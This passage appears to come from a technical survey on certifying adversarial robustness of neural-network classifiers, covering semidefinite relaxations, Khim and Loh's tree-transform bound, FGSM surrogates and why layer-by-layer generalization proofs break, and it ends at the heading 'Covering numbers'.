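The gradient is $\sum_j s_jv_ja_j$, where $s_j$ is 1 if unit $j$ is on and 0 if it is off. The input affects the gradient only through these states, so Raghunathan and colleagues drop the input and let each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1. Some of the resulting patterns may not occur for any input. For instance, the function $\rho(x)-\rho(-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. One of its two units is always off, but the formula gives a slope of 2 when both are on.

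**A quadratic programme.** The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest inner product with any $t$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1. The quantity to compute is therefore

$$\max_{s\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d} t^\top W_1^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\,s,$$

where $\mathrm{diag}(v)$ is the matrix with $v$ on its diagonal. Substituting $s=(\mathbf 1+s')/2$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones, puts $s'$ on the same scale as $t$. With $u=(1,t,s')$ stacked into one vector, the objective becomes $\frac14u^\top Qu$, where

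$$Q(v,W_1)=\begin{bmatrix}0&v^\top W_1&0\\ W_1^\top v&0&W_1^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)\\ 0&\mathrm{diag}(v)W_1&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

This problem is still hard because it multiplies unknowns together. It resembles the maximum-cut problem, in which the goal is to split a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

A linear programme maximises a linear function of some numbers, subject to linear inequalities. In a semidefinite programme, the numbers are the entries of a symmetric matrix $P$, with the extra condition that $P$ is positive semidefinite, written $P\succeq0$. This means that $z^\top Pz\ge0$ for every vector $z$, or equivalently that the entries of $P$ are the pairwise inner products of some list of vectors. Such matrices form a convex set, so every local maximum is a global maximum, and standard software can solve the problem to high accuracy in polynomial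 time.

The objective $u^\top Qu$ is a linear function of the matrix $uu^\top$, namely $\langle Q,uu^\top\rangle$, the sum of the products of matching entries. That matrix is positive semidefinite, and its diagonal entries are at most 1. The relaxation keeps these two conditions and forgets that the matrix came from a single vector:

$$\Lambda(v,W_1)=\frac14\max_{P\succeq0,\;P_{ii}\le1}\langle Q(v,W_1),P\rangle,\qquad g(x')\le g(x)+\varepsilon\,\Lambda(v,W_1).$$

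In effect, the relaxation replaces numbers between −1 and 1 by vectors of length at most 1, and products by inner products. This extra freedom can only raise the maximum. In the two-unit example, suppose the vector for the constant points east and the vectors for the two units point north-east and south-east. With the best choice of vectors for $t$, the objective reaches $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$ instead of 2. The limit is now −1.1 + 0.5 × 2.41 ≈ 0.11. Because this is positive, the relaxation fails to certify the input, even though no attack can defeat it.

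*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that Λ is always less than 1.783 times the maximum over free on/off states, which limits how much the semidefinite step can overestimate that maximum. The paper also proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the maximum arbitrarily closely.

### An error in the printed matrix

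The matrix $Q$ above differs from the one that Raghunathan and colleagues print. Theirs pairs the constant with $s'$ instead of $t$, which amounts to maximising $\frac12(\mathbf 1+t)^\top W_1^\top\mathrm{diag}(v)s'$, where the 1 is added to $t$ but should be added to $s'$.

The difference matters even for a network with one hidden unit, $g(x)=\rho(x_1-x_2)$, where $W_1=(1,-1)$ and $v=1$. When the unit is on, raising $x_1$ by ε and lowering $x_2$ by ε raises $g$ by 2ε. The matrix above gives 2ε, but the printed matrix gives only ε, because its constant entry is 1 − 1 = 0. The printed formula is therefore not an upper bound. Yin and colleagues reproduce it unchanged, while Wang and colleagues place the constant correctly when they compare their programme with the original. The error is easy to fix and does not affect the generalization theorem below. The certified error rates in the original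 paper are valid only if the code that produced them used the correct matrix.

### One sensitivity for every input

The term $\Lambda(v,W_1)$ depends on the weights and not on $x$. It limits how fast the score difference can change anywhere in the input space, so one semidefinite programme per pair of classes covers every image. Raghunathan and colleagues solved each programme in about ten minutes, and all pairs of ten digits in roughly eight hours. The disadvantage is that the bound subtracts as much from an image's margin where the function is flat as where it is steepest.

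Wang and colleagues measured how tight such global bounds are on small networks trained on MNIST. With 16 hidden units, the semidefinite bound for one output was 185.2. A search over all on/off patterns of the hidden units gave 175.2, which was also the largest gradient found among 200,000 random inputs. Allowing every pattern therefore did not loosen the bound for that network, and the semidefinite relaxation loosened it by about 6%. Multiplying the norms of the two weight matrices gave a bound of 578.5.

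For training, Raghunathan and colleagues added Λ for each pair of classes as a penalty, and avoided solving a semidefinite programme at every step by using an inequality that holds for any vector $c$:

$$\langle Q,P\rangle\le (d+m+1)\,\lambda^+_{\max}\big(Q-\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)+\sum_j\max(c_j,0).$$

Here $\lambda^+_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all eigenvalues are negative. The algorithm adjusts $c$ together with the weights, and any $c$ it reaches gives a valid bound.

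Their MNIST network had 500 hidden units and an error rate of 4.2% without an attack. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1 for this network and for one of the same size that Kolter and Wong trained to minimise a different bound, based on linear programming.

| Training minimised | Error under PGD | Semidefinite limit on error | Linear-programming limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite limit | 15% | 35% | 99% |
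| Linear-programming limit | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The second network's true robust error must lie between 22% and 26%, so the semidefinite bound of 93% is very loose. Each method gives useful bounds only for networks trained to suit it. Both bounds were vacuous for a network trained with ordinary adversarial training, although PGD produced an error rate of only about 11%.

### The generalization theorem

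For the generalization bound, it is an advantage that the sensitivity does not depend on $x$. The robust margin of a linear classifier was its ordinary margin minus $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, the same amount for every example. Yin and colleagues build a surrogate of the same form for the network. Since $Q$ is linear in $v$, the sensitivity for a pair of classes is at most the sum of the sensitivities for each class alone. They replace this sum by twice the largest one,

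$$\bar\Lambda(f)=2\max_k\Lambda(w_{2,k},W_1),$$

and define the surrogate loss as the ramp loss of $M(f(x),y)-\varepsilon\bar\Lambda(f)$, where $M(f(x),y)$ is the ordinary margin. This loss is never smaller than the robust zero-one loss. The replacement makes the deduction independent of the label as well as the input, at some cost: if two classes had identical second-layer weights, no attack could change the difference between their scores, but the deduction would remain.

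The complexity of the surrogate then splits into two parts. The first is the complexity of the ordinary margins on unaltered inputs. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) had already bounded this part with a covering argument, which approximates the class with finitely many functions. The second is the complexity of a constant shift, which, as in the linear case, is of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the largest possible shift. That shift is at most $2\varepsilon b_1b_2$, with $b_1$ and $b_2$ as defined below, because no entry of $P$ exceeds 1 in absolute value.

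The theorem assumes the following:

- The network has one hidden layer with ReLU units and no other kind of layer.
- The attacker may move each coordinate by up to ε.
- The spectral norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$, meaning the largest factors by which they can stretch a vector, are at most $s_1$ and $s_2$.
- The absolute values of all the entries of $W_1$ add up to at most $b_1$.
- The Euclidean norms of the second-layer weight vectors $w_{2,k}$, one for each class, add up to at most $b_2$.
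- The margin γ and the four norm limits are fixed before the sample arrives, and the training examples are independent draws from the distribution that also supplies the test examples.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for all such networks at once:

$$\begin{aligned}R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le{}&\frac1n\#\{i:M(f(x_i),y_i)-\varepsilon\bar\Lambda(f)\le\gamma\}\\&+\frac2\gamma\left[\frac4{n^{3/2}}+\frac{60\ln n\,\ln(2d_{\max})}{n}\,\|X\|_F\,s_1s_2\Big(\big(\tfrac{b_1}{s_1}\big)^{2/3}+\big(\tfrac{b_2}{s_2}\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\right]\\&+\frac{2\varepsilon b_1b_2}{\gamma\sqrt n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.\end{aligned}$$

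Here $R_{\mathrm{rob}}$ uses the zero-one loss, $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared norms of the training inputs, and $d_{\max}$ is the largest of the input dimension, the number of hidden units and the number of classes.

Yin and colleagues print $1/\gamma$ instead of $2/\gamma$ in the second line because they dropped the factor 2 that multiplies the complexity in the robust corollary. That factor should also double the attack term on the third line, but the halving argument of Awasthi and colleagues applies to this term, so the printed value is correct.

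For fixed $b_1$, the dimension $d$ appears explicitly only in a logarithm. Yin and colleagues take this as a reason to keep the ℓ1 norm of the first layer small. But holding $b_1$ fixed while $d$ grows is a strong condition, because $b_1$ limits a sum over all $dm$ first-layer weights (392,000 in the MNIST network above).

### Two kinds of looseness

The first line of the bound counts the training examples that the relaxation fails to certify with a margin of γ. For the network in the table that minimised the linear-programming limit, a similar count would stay close to 93% of the training images however large $n$ became.

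The complexity term shrinks with $n$, but it starts out very large. MNIST has $n=60{,}000$, $d=784$ and a typical image norm of 9.4. For networks with at most 784 hidden units, the second line is at least about $1050\,s_1s_2/\gamma$, since $b_1\ge s_1$ and $b_2\ge s_2$. The margin of an image cannot exceed $\sqrt2\,s_1s_2$ times its norm, or about $13\,s_1s_2$. If $\gamma$ is small enough for a typical image to pass the test on the first line, the second line is therefore at least 79. This holds for every network in the class, and reducing the term below 1 would require more than a billion training images. By contrast, certificates on 10,000 fresh test images would bound the robust risk of the first network in the table by about 36%.

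The attack term, the new part of the theorem, is negligible compared with the covering term. For $K$ classes it is at most $\varepsilon K/45{,}500$ times as large, because $b_2\le Ks_2$. With ε = 0.1 and ten digit classes, the ratio is below 1/45,000, and it would stay below 1/700 even if a sharper proof reduced the constant 60 to 1. So the attack hardly affects the complexity and weakens the bound mainly through the deduction $\varepsilon\bar\Lambda(f)$ from every training margin, much as it did for linear classifiers.

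### Certificates for deeper networks

Later semidefinite certificates reduced the first kind of looseness. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) encoded each unit directly instead of summarising the network by its gradient. The equation $z=\max(x,0)$ holds exactly when $z\ge0$, $z\ge x$ and $z(z-x)=0$. These conditions are linear or quadratic, so the same relaxation applies to them, for any number of layers. The programme now includes the range of permitted inputs around each image, which makes the certificate tighter, but it must be solved separately for every image. This method gave one of the first non-trivial certificates at ε = 0.1 for a moderately large MNIST network with ordinary adversarial training. On networks trained to minimise another relaxation, it gave tighter certificates than that relaxation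 did.

Zhang found that this version is exact for one hidden layer, under mild conditions, in a variant of the attack problem where the attacker aims for outputs within a given distance of a target. With several layers, it is usually loose.

Other methods use a single limit, for all inputs, on how fast a network's output can change. LipSDP, described in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), computes this limit for deep networks under ℓ2 perturbations, using the known range of each activation function's slope. Wang and colleagues extended this approach to ℓ∞ attacks. For an eight-layer MNIST network with 64 units per hidden layer, their limit was 8,327, compared with 82 million from multiplying matrix norms. The largest gradient they found by sampling was 1,131, so their limit may be up to about seven times too high.

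The main obstacle is computing time, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit for pure semidefinite methods at about 10,000 neurons. It uses the semidefinite relaxation only to derive a tighter linear bound, with one extra parameter per layer, and inserts that bound into a faster method that passes linear bounds from layer to layer. On a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, the combined method certified 63.5% of the tested images against ℓ2 attacks, compared with 2.5% for the fast method alone and 47.5% for multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants. The gain is specific to ℓ2 attacks, since the fast methods already handle ℓ∞ attacks well.

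A tighter certificate does not by itself give a generalization bound, which must also limit how well the certified losses of the whole class can fit random signs. The theorem of Yin and colleagues provides this limit only because it subtracts the same amount from every example's margin. When a certificate solves a separate programme for each image, the best $P$ changes with both the image and the weights, so the margin no longer splits into an ordinary margin and a constant. The true robust loss presents the same difficulty. A global limit for a deep network would preserve the split, but it would also keep the covering term, which is the larger problem.

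### The four-layer experiment

Yin and colleagues tested the advice about ℓ1 norms on a ReLU network with two convolutional layers and then two fully connected ones. They trained it on the full MNIST training set against PGD, with the same ℓ1 penalty as in their linear experiments, and then attacked the training and test images with PGD. The gap between the training and test error rates under attack shrank as the penalty weight λ grew.

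The theorem does not cover this network, which has too many layers and contains convolutions. The experiment also compared errors under PGD, which may miss successful attacks, whereas the theorem concerns a surrogate that overstates the robust loss. The result is still evidence that ℓ1 penalties can reduce the robust gap in practice. But this experiment, like the linear ones, tested no other penalty, and a smaller gap may only reflect a worse fit to the training data.

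A closer test would be to train networks with one hidden layer to the same robust training error under different penalties, then compare their gaps with $b_1b_2$ and the other norms in the bound. If the gap followed $b_1b_2$ more closely than the spectral norms, that would favour the ℓ1 explanation. Even then, the attack term could not explain the size of the gap. For the MNIST network with $s_1=s_2=1$, γ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the attack term is $0.0008\,b_1b_2$, and the rest of the bound exceeds 1,000.

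## The tree-transform bound, and what surrogate losses can prove

Yin and colleagues kept the complexity of their surrogate manageable by subtracting the same constant from every margin, but their theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. Khim and Loh built a surrogate that works for any number of fully connected layers. They replace the real attacker, who must choose a single altered input, with a stronger one who may send a different altered input along each path through the network. This attacker is easier to analyse because the best input for each path doesn't depend on the others.

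### One altered input for each path

Khim and Loh illustrate the idea with a network that has two hidden layers of two units each. Let $c_k$ be the weight vector of unit $k$ in the first hidden layer, $a_{jk}$ the weight from that unit to unit $j$ in the second hidden layer, and $b_j$ the weight from unit $j$ to the output. With activation function $s$, the score is

$$f(x)=\sum_{j}b_j\,s\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\,s(\langle c_k,x\rangle)\Big).$$

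Suppose the label is +1, so that the attacker wants a low score. The construction starts at the output and moves down.

1. Give each unit in the second hidden layer its own copy of the input. If $b_j$ is positive, the attacker alters copy $j$ to make the output of unit $j$ as small as possible. If $b_j$ is negative, the attacker makes it as large as possible.
2. Do the same one layer down, so that each second-layer unit receives separate copies through the two first-layer units. There are now four altered inputs, one for each path, and a drawing of the network has become a tree.
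3. Each copy now affects only one linear score, $\langle c_k,x\rangle$. The formula for linear classifiers applies, and the attacker can move this score by $\varepsilon\|c_k\|_{r^*}$ in either direction.

The signs of the weights along the path determine the direction. The result is the tree transform of $f$:

$$Tf(x,y)=\sum_{j}b_j\,s\Big(\sum_k a_{jk}\,s\big(\langle c_k,x\rangle-y\,\mathrm{sgn}(b_ja_{jk})\,\varepsilon\|c_k\|_{r^*}\big)\Big).$$

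Deeper networks need more rounds of the second step, and the sign is then the sign of the product of all the path's weights above the first layer.

A numerical example shows how much each step loosens the bound. Let the first-layer units compute $u_1=\rho(x_1+x_2)$ and $u_2=\rho(x_1)$, the second-layer units $h_1=\rho(u_1-u_2)$ and $h_2=\rho(u_1+u_2)$, and the output $f=3h_1-h_2$. At $x=(1,3)$ the score is 4. The attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.5.

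| Altered inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by all units | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Two, one for each second-layer unit | 2.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| Four, one for each path | 1.5 | 6.5 | −2 |

No real attack can change the prediction at this input, yet the tree transform is negative, so the surrogate counts the example as an error. The last row uses $x_1 = 0.5$ in one of the units that feed $h_1$ and $x_1 = 1.5$ in the other. All the units stay on throughout the perturbation set, so the network is linear there and the whole excess comes from such inconsistent inputs. The transform is exact when the same perturbation is the attacker's best choice for every path. For example, when all the weights are nonnegative and the attack is ℓ∞, that perturbation lowers every coordinate by ε.

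The tree transform can be computed with two numbers per unit, even though the number of paths is the product of the layer widths, or ten billion for five hidden layers of 100 units. Because there are so many paths, Khim and Loh consider the transform impractical to compute for large networks, and propose restricting the signs of the weights to reduce the number of different perturbations. But the copies that reach a first-layer unit differ only in sign, so its linear score takes only two values. Every later unit needs only a lowest and a highest value, so 1,000 numbers are enough for the five-layer example. For ℓ∞ attacks, this calculation is known in work on certification as interval bound propagation.

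### Why the transformed loss is an upper bound

The proof repeats one inequality. For an increasing, continuous activation $s$ and any continuous functions $g_j$ of the altered input,

$$\min_{x'}\sum_j b_j\,s(g_j(x'))\;\ge\;\sum_j\min_{x'} b_j\,s(g_j(x'))\;=\;\sum_{b_j>0}b_j\,s\big(\min_{x'} g_j(x')\big)+\sum_{b_j<0}b_j\,s\big(\max_{x'} g_j(x')\big),$$

with every minimum and maximum over $B(x)$. The inequality holds because separate minima add up to no more than any value at a shared input. The equality holds because $s$ is increasing: a positive multiple of $s(g_j)$ is smallest where $g_j$ is smallest, and a negative multiple is smallest where $g_j$ is largest.

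In a network, each $g_j$ is again a weighted sum of activations, so the same step applies to its minimum and, with the directions reversed, to its maximum. After the last activation only a linear function remains, and its minimum and maximum are exact. Hence $Tf(x,+1)\le\min_{x'}f(x')$. The mirror-image argument gives $Tf(x,-1)\ge\max_{x'}f(x')$. For both labels,

$$y\,Tf(x,y)\;\le\;\min_{x'\in B(x)}y f(x').$$

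If the loss never rises as the margin grows, the loss of $Tf$ is therefore at least the robust loss of $f$.

The argument requires both the activation function and the loss to be monotone. ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent are increasing, but GELU, a common activation in language models, decreases for some negative inputs, so the proof does not cover it. Squared error is not monotone because it grows when a prediction is too high and when it is too low. Khim and Loh handle regression by treating these two kinds of error separately, which doubles the complexity term.

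### The complexity bound

Let the network have $L$ layers of weights $W_1,\dots,W_L$, and so $L-1$ hidden layers. Khim and Loh assume the following:

- Every activation is increasing, changes no faster than its input, and satisfies $s(0)=0$.
- The ∞-operator norm of $W_l$ is at most $\alpha_l$. This norm is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any one unit.
- The Frobenius norm of $W_1$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is at most $M_F$.
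- Each row $c_k$ of $W_1$ satisfies $\|c_k\|_{r^*}\le M_*$, where $r^*$ belongs to the dual of the attack norm.
- Every training input has Euclidean norm at most $R$.

The complexity of the transformed class $T\!F$ then satisfies

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(T\!F)\;\le\;\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_L\,\big(M_FR+\varepsilon M_*\big)\,\frac{1+\sqrt{2(L-1)\ln2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The printed version also contains $\alpha_1$, but it cancels. The proof uses $M_F$ only to limit the Euclidean norm of a single row, so the largest row norm can replace it, which makes the bound smaller.

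Khim and Loh remove the layers one at a time from the output down, as Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir did for ordinary networks. A weighted sum of unit outputs is at most $\alpha_l$ times the largest of them in absolute value, so each layer contributes a factor $\alpha_l$. Removing the absolute value and the activation adds another factor of 2 per layer. Khim and Loh bound an exponential of the random sum and take the logarithm at the end, so the factors of 2 contribute only a square root of the depth instead of multiplying to $2^{L-1}$.

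This procedure fails for the true robust loss because the best altered input depends on all the layers together. In the tree transform, the attack enters only as a shift of $\pm\varepsilon\|c_k\|_{r^*}$ in the first layer, and the later weights affect only its sign. The first-layer step of the proof therefore involves a random sum of the inputs and a constant shift, just as it does for a linear classifier.

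For a loss with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, the standard theorem now gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all $f$ in the class at once,

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\ell(Tf(x,y),y)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(Tf(x_i,y_i),y_i)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(T\!F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In Corollary 2 and the multiclass versions, Khim and Loh state the first inequality here as an equality. They prove only the inequality, and the network in the table rules out equality because its lowest score is 2 and its tree transform is −2. The error doesn't affect the bound on the risk, but a reader who took the equality literally would conclude that the tree loss is the robust loss and that the theorem therefore bounds the robust generalization gap.

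A second version of the bound replaces the tree loss on the training set with the ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty. The penalty is $\varepsilon M_*\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_L$ times the average slope of the loss, and this slope is close to 0 when $Tf$ classifies the training examples correctly by a wide margin. The product $\varepsilon M_*\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_L$ is an upper bound on the difference between $Tf(x,y)$ and $f(x)$. In the numerical example it equals 8, while the tree transform lowers the score by 6 and the best real attack lowers it by 2. The proof covers cross-entropy capped at 1, although the statement omits the cap.

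With $K$ classes, Khim and Loh transform each class's score separately and use the ramp loss of width $\gamma$ (their $\rho$). The factor in front of the complexity then rises from 2 to $8K/\gamma$, which is $80/\gamma$ for ten classes.

MNIST has 60,000 training images and ten classes. For a network with one hidden layer, no margin can exceed $2\alpha_2MR$, where $M$ is the largest Euclidean norm of a row of $W_1$. With γ at this maximum, the complexity term is 0.36, which is too large to be of much use but far below 79, the best value from the covering argument of Yin and colleagues. A real network's margins are far smaller than this maximum, so its complexity term is much larger.

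The shortfall grows quickly with depth. If hidden layers have 500 units and random weights scaled so that typical signals keep the same size from layer to layer, the absolute weights entering a unit add up to about 25. Each extra layer then multiplies the bound by at least that much while typical scores stay about the same, so the bound grows much faster with depth than its factor $\sqrt{L}$ suggests.

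### A network that always outputs zero

The network $f(x)=\rho(x)-\rho(x)$ shows how the errors of the two surrogates differ. It has one input and two identical hidden units with output weights 1 and −1. Its output is always zero, so an attack meant to raise the score has no effect.

The tree transform gives the two paths different inputs. One unit receives $x+\varepsilon$ and the other $x-\varepsilon$, and the score becomes

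$$\rho(x+\varepsilon)-\rho(x-\varepsilon)=2\varepsilon\qquad\text{for }x\ge\varepsilon.$$

The semidefinite surrogate is based on the gradient relaxation, which uses a single displacement of at most ε but lets each unit be on or off independently. The slope of the network is $s_1-s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states of the two units. These states are always equal, but the relaxation allows $s_1=1$ and $s_2=0$, which gives a slope of 1 and an apparent effect of ε. The semidefinite step does not increase this value if it uses the corrected matrix; the matrix as printed would give 2ε.

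The tree transform drops the constraint that the units share an input, while the relaxation drops the link between the units' states. If we replace ReLU with the identity function, no unit can switch off, and the relaxation gives the correct answer, 0, but the tree transform still gives 2ε. In the region $x\le-\varepsilon$, both units are off for every permitted input, so the tree transform is 0. The relaxation still gives ε there because it uses the same sensitivity for every input.

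With output weights $B$ and $-B$, the network still outputs zero, but the two excesses grow to $2B\varepsilon$ and $B\varepsilon$. Both surrogates therefore depend on the function and on how the weights represent it.

### Comparing the two surrogates

Khim and Loh compare the two losses on a ReLU network with three inputs, two hidden units and three classes. The hidden units have weights (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30). The output weights are (1, 1) for class 1, (−a, −a) for class 2 and (−b, −b) for class 3, with $0<a<b$. At the input $(c,c,c)$ with $c>\varepsilon$, the correct class is 1, and its margin over the runner-up, class 2, is $66(1+a)c$.

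The best ℓ∞ attack lowers all three coordinates and reduces the margin by $66(1+a)\varepsilon$. The tree transform is exact here because the same perturbation is the worst case for every path. The surrogate of Yin and colleagues subtracts $132\varepsilon$, or $132b\varepsilon$ if $b$ is above 1. With $a=0.5$ and $b=10$, the true reduction is $99\varepsilon$ but the surrogate subtracts $1{,}320\varepsilon$, even though class 3 has the lowest score at this input and never overtakes the predicted class. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly $99\varepsilon$ when applied to classes 1 and 2 alone, so the excess comes from the deduction in the generalization theorem, which always uses the most sensitive class.

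To show that the tree loss can also be the larger one, Khim and Loh set $a=0.5$ and $b=0.6$ and calculate a semidefinite deduction of 79.2ε. The correct deduction is 132ε, because class 1 now has the largest sensitivity and they used that of class 3. No valid upper bound could be tighter than the tree transform in this example, because the tree transform is exact.

Their conclusion is nevertheless correct, and a variant of the zero network proves it. For $f(x)=\rho(x)+\rho(x)-\rho(x)$ with label +1 and $x\ge\varepsilon$, a real attack lowers the score by ε, while the semidefinite surrogate subtracts 2ε and the tree transform subtracts 3ε. Neither surrogate is always tighter, and the theorems for the two surrogates cover different networks and attacks.

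| | Tree transform | Semidefinite surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | any number | one |
| Activations | increasing, slope at most 1, $s(0)=0$ | ReLU |
| Attack | any ℓr ball | ℓ∞ ball |
| Deduction from the margin | depends on the input and label | the same for every example |
| First-layer weights | largest row norms | spectral norm and sum of all absolute weights |
| Later weights | largest sum of absolute weights into a unit, for each layer | spectral norm and sum of the classes' Euclidean norms |

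Which bound has the smaller norms depends on the network. If 500 hidden units all have first-layer weights of similar size, the sum of all the absolute weights is about 500 times the sum for one unit. The attack term of Yin and colleagues uses the larger sum, while Khim and Loh's tree bound uses only the sum for one unit. In the second layer, the tree bound uses the sum of the absolute weights, while the bound of Yin and colleagues uses their Euclidean norm. For 500 weights of equal size, the sum is about 22 times the norm.

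### The FGSM surrogate

Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, use a surrogate of a different kind. They fix the attack in advance as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in every coordinate:

$$x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x),y)\big).$$

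The surrogate is the loss at this point, so the formula contains no maximum. For a linear classifier the step is the worst attack. For other networks it is just one permitted attack, and therefore

$$\ell(f(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}),y)\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{rob}}(f;x,y)\;\le\;\ell(Tf(x,y),y).$$

The first two losses can differ by 1, the largest possible amount. Changing the constant in the previous section's example from 1.1 to 0.8 gives $g(x)=\rho(x_1+x_2)+\rho(x_1-x_2)-0.8$. The gradient is zero at $(-0.1,0)$, so FGSM leaves that input unchanged, but the true attack succeeds because $g=0.1$ at the corner $(0.4,0.5)$. If all the data lay at $(-0.1,0)$, the error under FGSM would be 0 and the robust error would be 1.

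Gao and Wang assume that the weight matrices have bounded spectral norms and low rank, and obtain a complexity bound that does not grow with depth. In the dissertation *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*, Gao explains that such a network equals a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of a few variables. If a layer has rank 3, for instance, everything after it depends on the input through only three numbers, however many layers follow. Experiments on synthetic data were consistent with this independence from depth.

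The result also requires the gradient of the loss to stay at least κ in size over the whole domain, and κ appears in the denominator of the bound. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) shows where such a condition comes from, in a lemma for the ℓ2 version of the attack. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are two gradients and at least one has length κ or more, then

$$\Big\|\varepsilon\frac{z_1}{\|z_1\|}-\varepsilon\frac{z_2}{\|z_2\|}\Big\|\;\le\;\frac{2\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\|z_1-z_2\|.$$

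A complexity proof compares networks with nearly equal weights. If the activations are smooth, these networks also have nearly equal gradients, but when the gradients are tiny, they can point in opposite directions. In one dimension, gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 differ by only 0.002, but the resulting attacks are at opposite ends of the perturbation set, 2ε apart. With the sign attack, this can happen in each coordinate separately.

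Xiao and colleagues object that the condition may fail in practice and that the bound becomes infinite as κ approaches zero. Good training makes this worse because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. On an example with $p=0.9999$, the factor is 0.0001, so κ is at most 0.0001 times the gradient of the margin at that point.

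### Can a surrogate bound the gap?

Xiao and colleagues group the tree, semidefinite and FGSM losses together and say that none of them can bound the robust generalization gap. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao and Sun, 2024) similarly divides earlier results for deep networks into those that analyse a surrogate and those with an extra factor of at least $\sqrt m$ or $\sqrt d$. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the tree loss does bound the robust risk. Their narrower objection there is that the bound's training term differs from the quantity that adversarial training minimises, and that the bound does not directly describe the difference between training and test performance.

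Subtracting the empirical robust risk turns the tree-transform theorem into a bound on the gap:

$$R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\;\le\;\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(Tf(x_i,y_i),y_i)-\hat R_{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\Big]+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(T\!F)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term in brackets is the surrogate's slack on the training set, which may not shrink with more data. Suppose every input in the two-layer example is $(1,3)$ with label +1. The robust error is 0 on both training and test data, but the tree loss is 1 on every example, so the right-hand side is at least 1 for any $n$.

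The slack cannot be left out. In any class of one-hidden-layer image classifiers with bounded scores, we can give each network two more hidden units that both copy the first pixel, with output weights $B$ and $-B$. These units cancel, so the predictions, robust losses and robust gap stay the same. But because pixel values are never negative, the tree transform now lowers every margin by at least an additional $B\varepsilon$. For large enough $B$, the tree version of the ramp loss is 1 for every classifier on every image. The Rademacher complexity of this surrogate loss class is then zero, however large the robust gap of the original class may be. Xiao and colleagues are therefore right that the complexity of a surrogate class cannot replace the adversarial Rademacher complexity.

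The tree and semidefinite losses can sometimes bound the gap. If the average tree loss on the training set is 0.05 and the other terms add up to 0.03, the robust risk is at most 0.08, and so is the gap, because the empirical robust risk cannot be negative. Whether the slack can be this small depends mostly on how the network was trained. In the MNIST experiments in the previous section, the linear-programming limit had a slack of at most four percentage points for the network trained to minimise it, but was vacuous for the network with ordinary adversarial training. The objection that surrogate losses cannot bound the gap is therefore strongest for adversarial training with PGD, the case that most needs an explanation.

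The objection holds in full for the FGSM loss. This surrogate lies below the robust loss, so a theorem that bounds it bounds neither the robust risk nor the gap. Bounding the robust risk would also require a bound on how much more the best attack raises the loss than FGSM does on new examples, which the complexity bound doesn't provide. The theorem does bound the error under FGSM itself, but that is useful only if the attacker uses FGSM.

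Another reply to the objection is to minimise the tree loss directly, as Khim and Loh suggest, so that training reduces the same term that appears in the bound. With two values per unit, this takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training, far less than they feared. But a low tree loss requires weights for which separate attacks on each path do little damage, and the zero network shows that this is stricter than robustness. Making the bound small may therefore require giving up some accuracy.

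## Bounding the true robust loss of a deep network

A proof that bounds the robust generalization gap itself, rather than a surrogate, must handle the worst-case margins $\min_{x'\in B(x)}yf(x')$ directly. This minimum has a closed form for linear classifiers but not for deep networks. Four papers published between 2020 and 2026 bound the gap for deep networks without one.

### Why layer-by-layer proofs break

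Standard proofs for deep networks handle one layer at a time. Once the first layer's weights are fixed, its outputs on the $n$ training inputs are $n$ fixed vectors, which serve as the sample for the second layer. The same happens at every later layer.

With an attacker, the sample is no longer fixed, because the attacked inputs depend on the network's weights. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has score $v\,\rho(x)$, and the attacker may shift a training input $x=1$ with label +1 by up to 0.5. To lower the score, the attacker moves the input to 0.5 if $v=1$ and to 1.5 if $v=-0.5$. The hidden unit's output then depends on $v$, a weight in the layer above it, whereas without the attacker it outputs 1 for every $v$.

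Inductive proofs that start from the output layer fail for the same reason. After removing the last layer, the next step requires the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the shallower network. Xiao and colleagues show that the remaining term instead evaluates the shallower network at the inputs that are worst for the whole network. These are generally not the worst inputs for the shallower network, so the term is not an adversarial Rademacher complexity and the induction cannot continue.

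### Covering numbers

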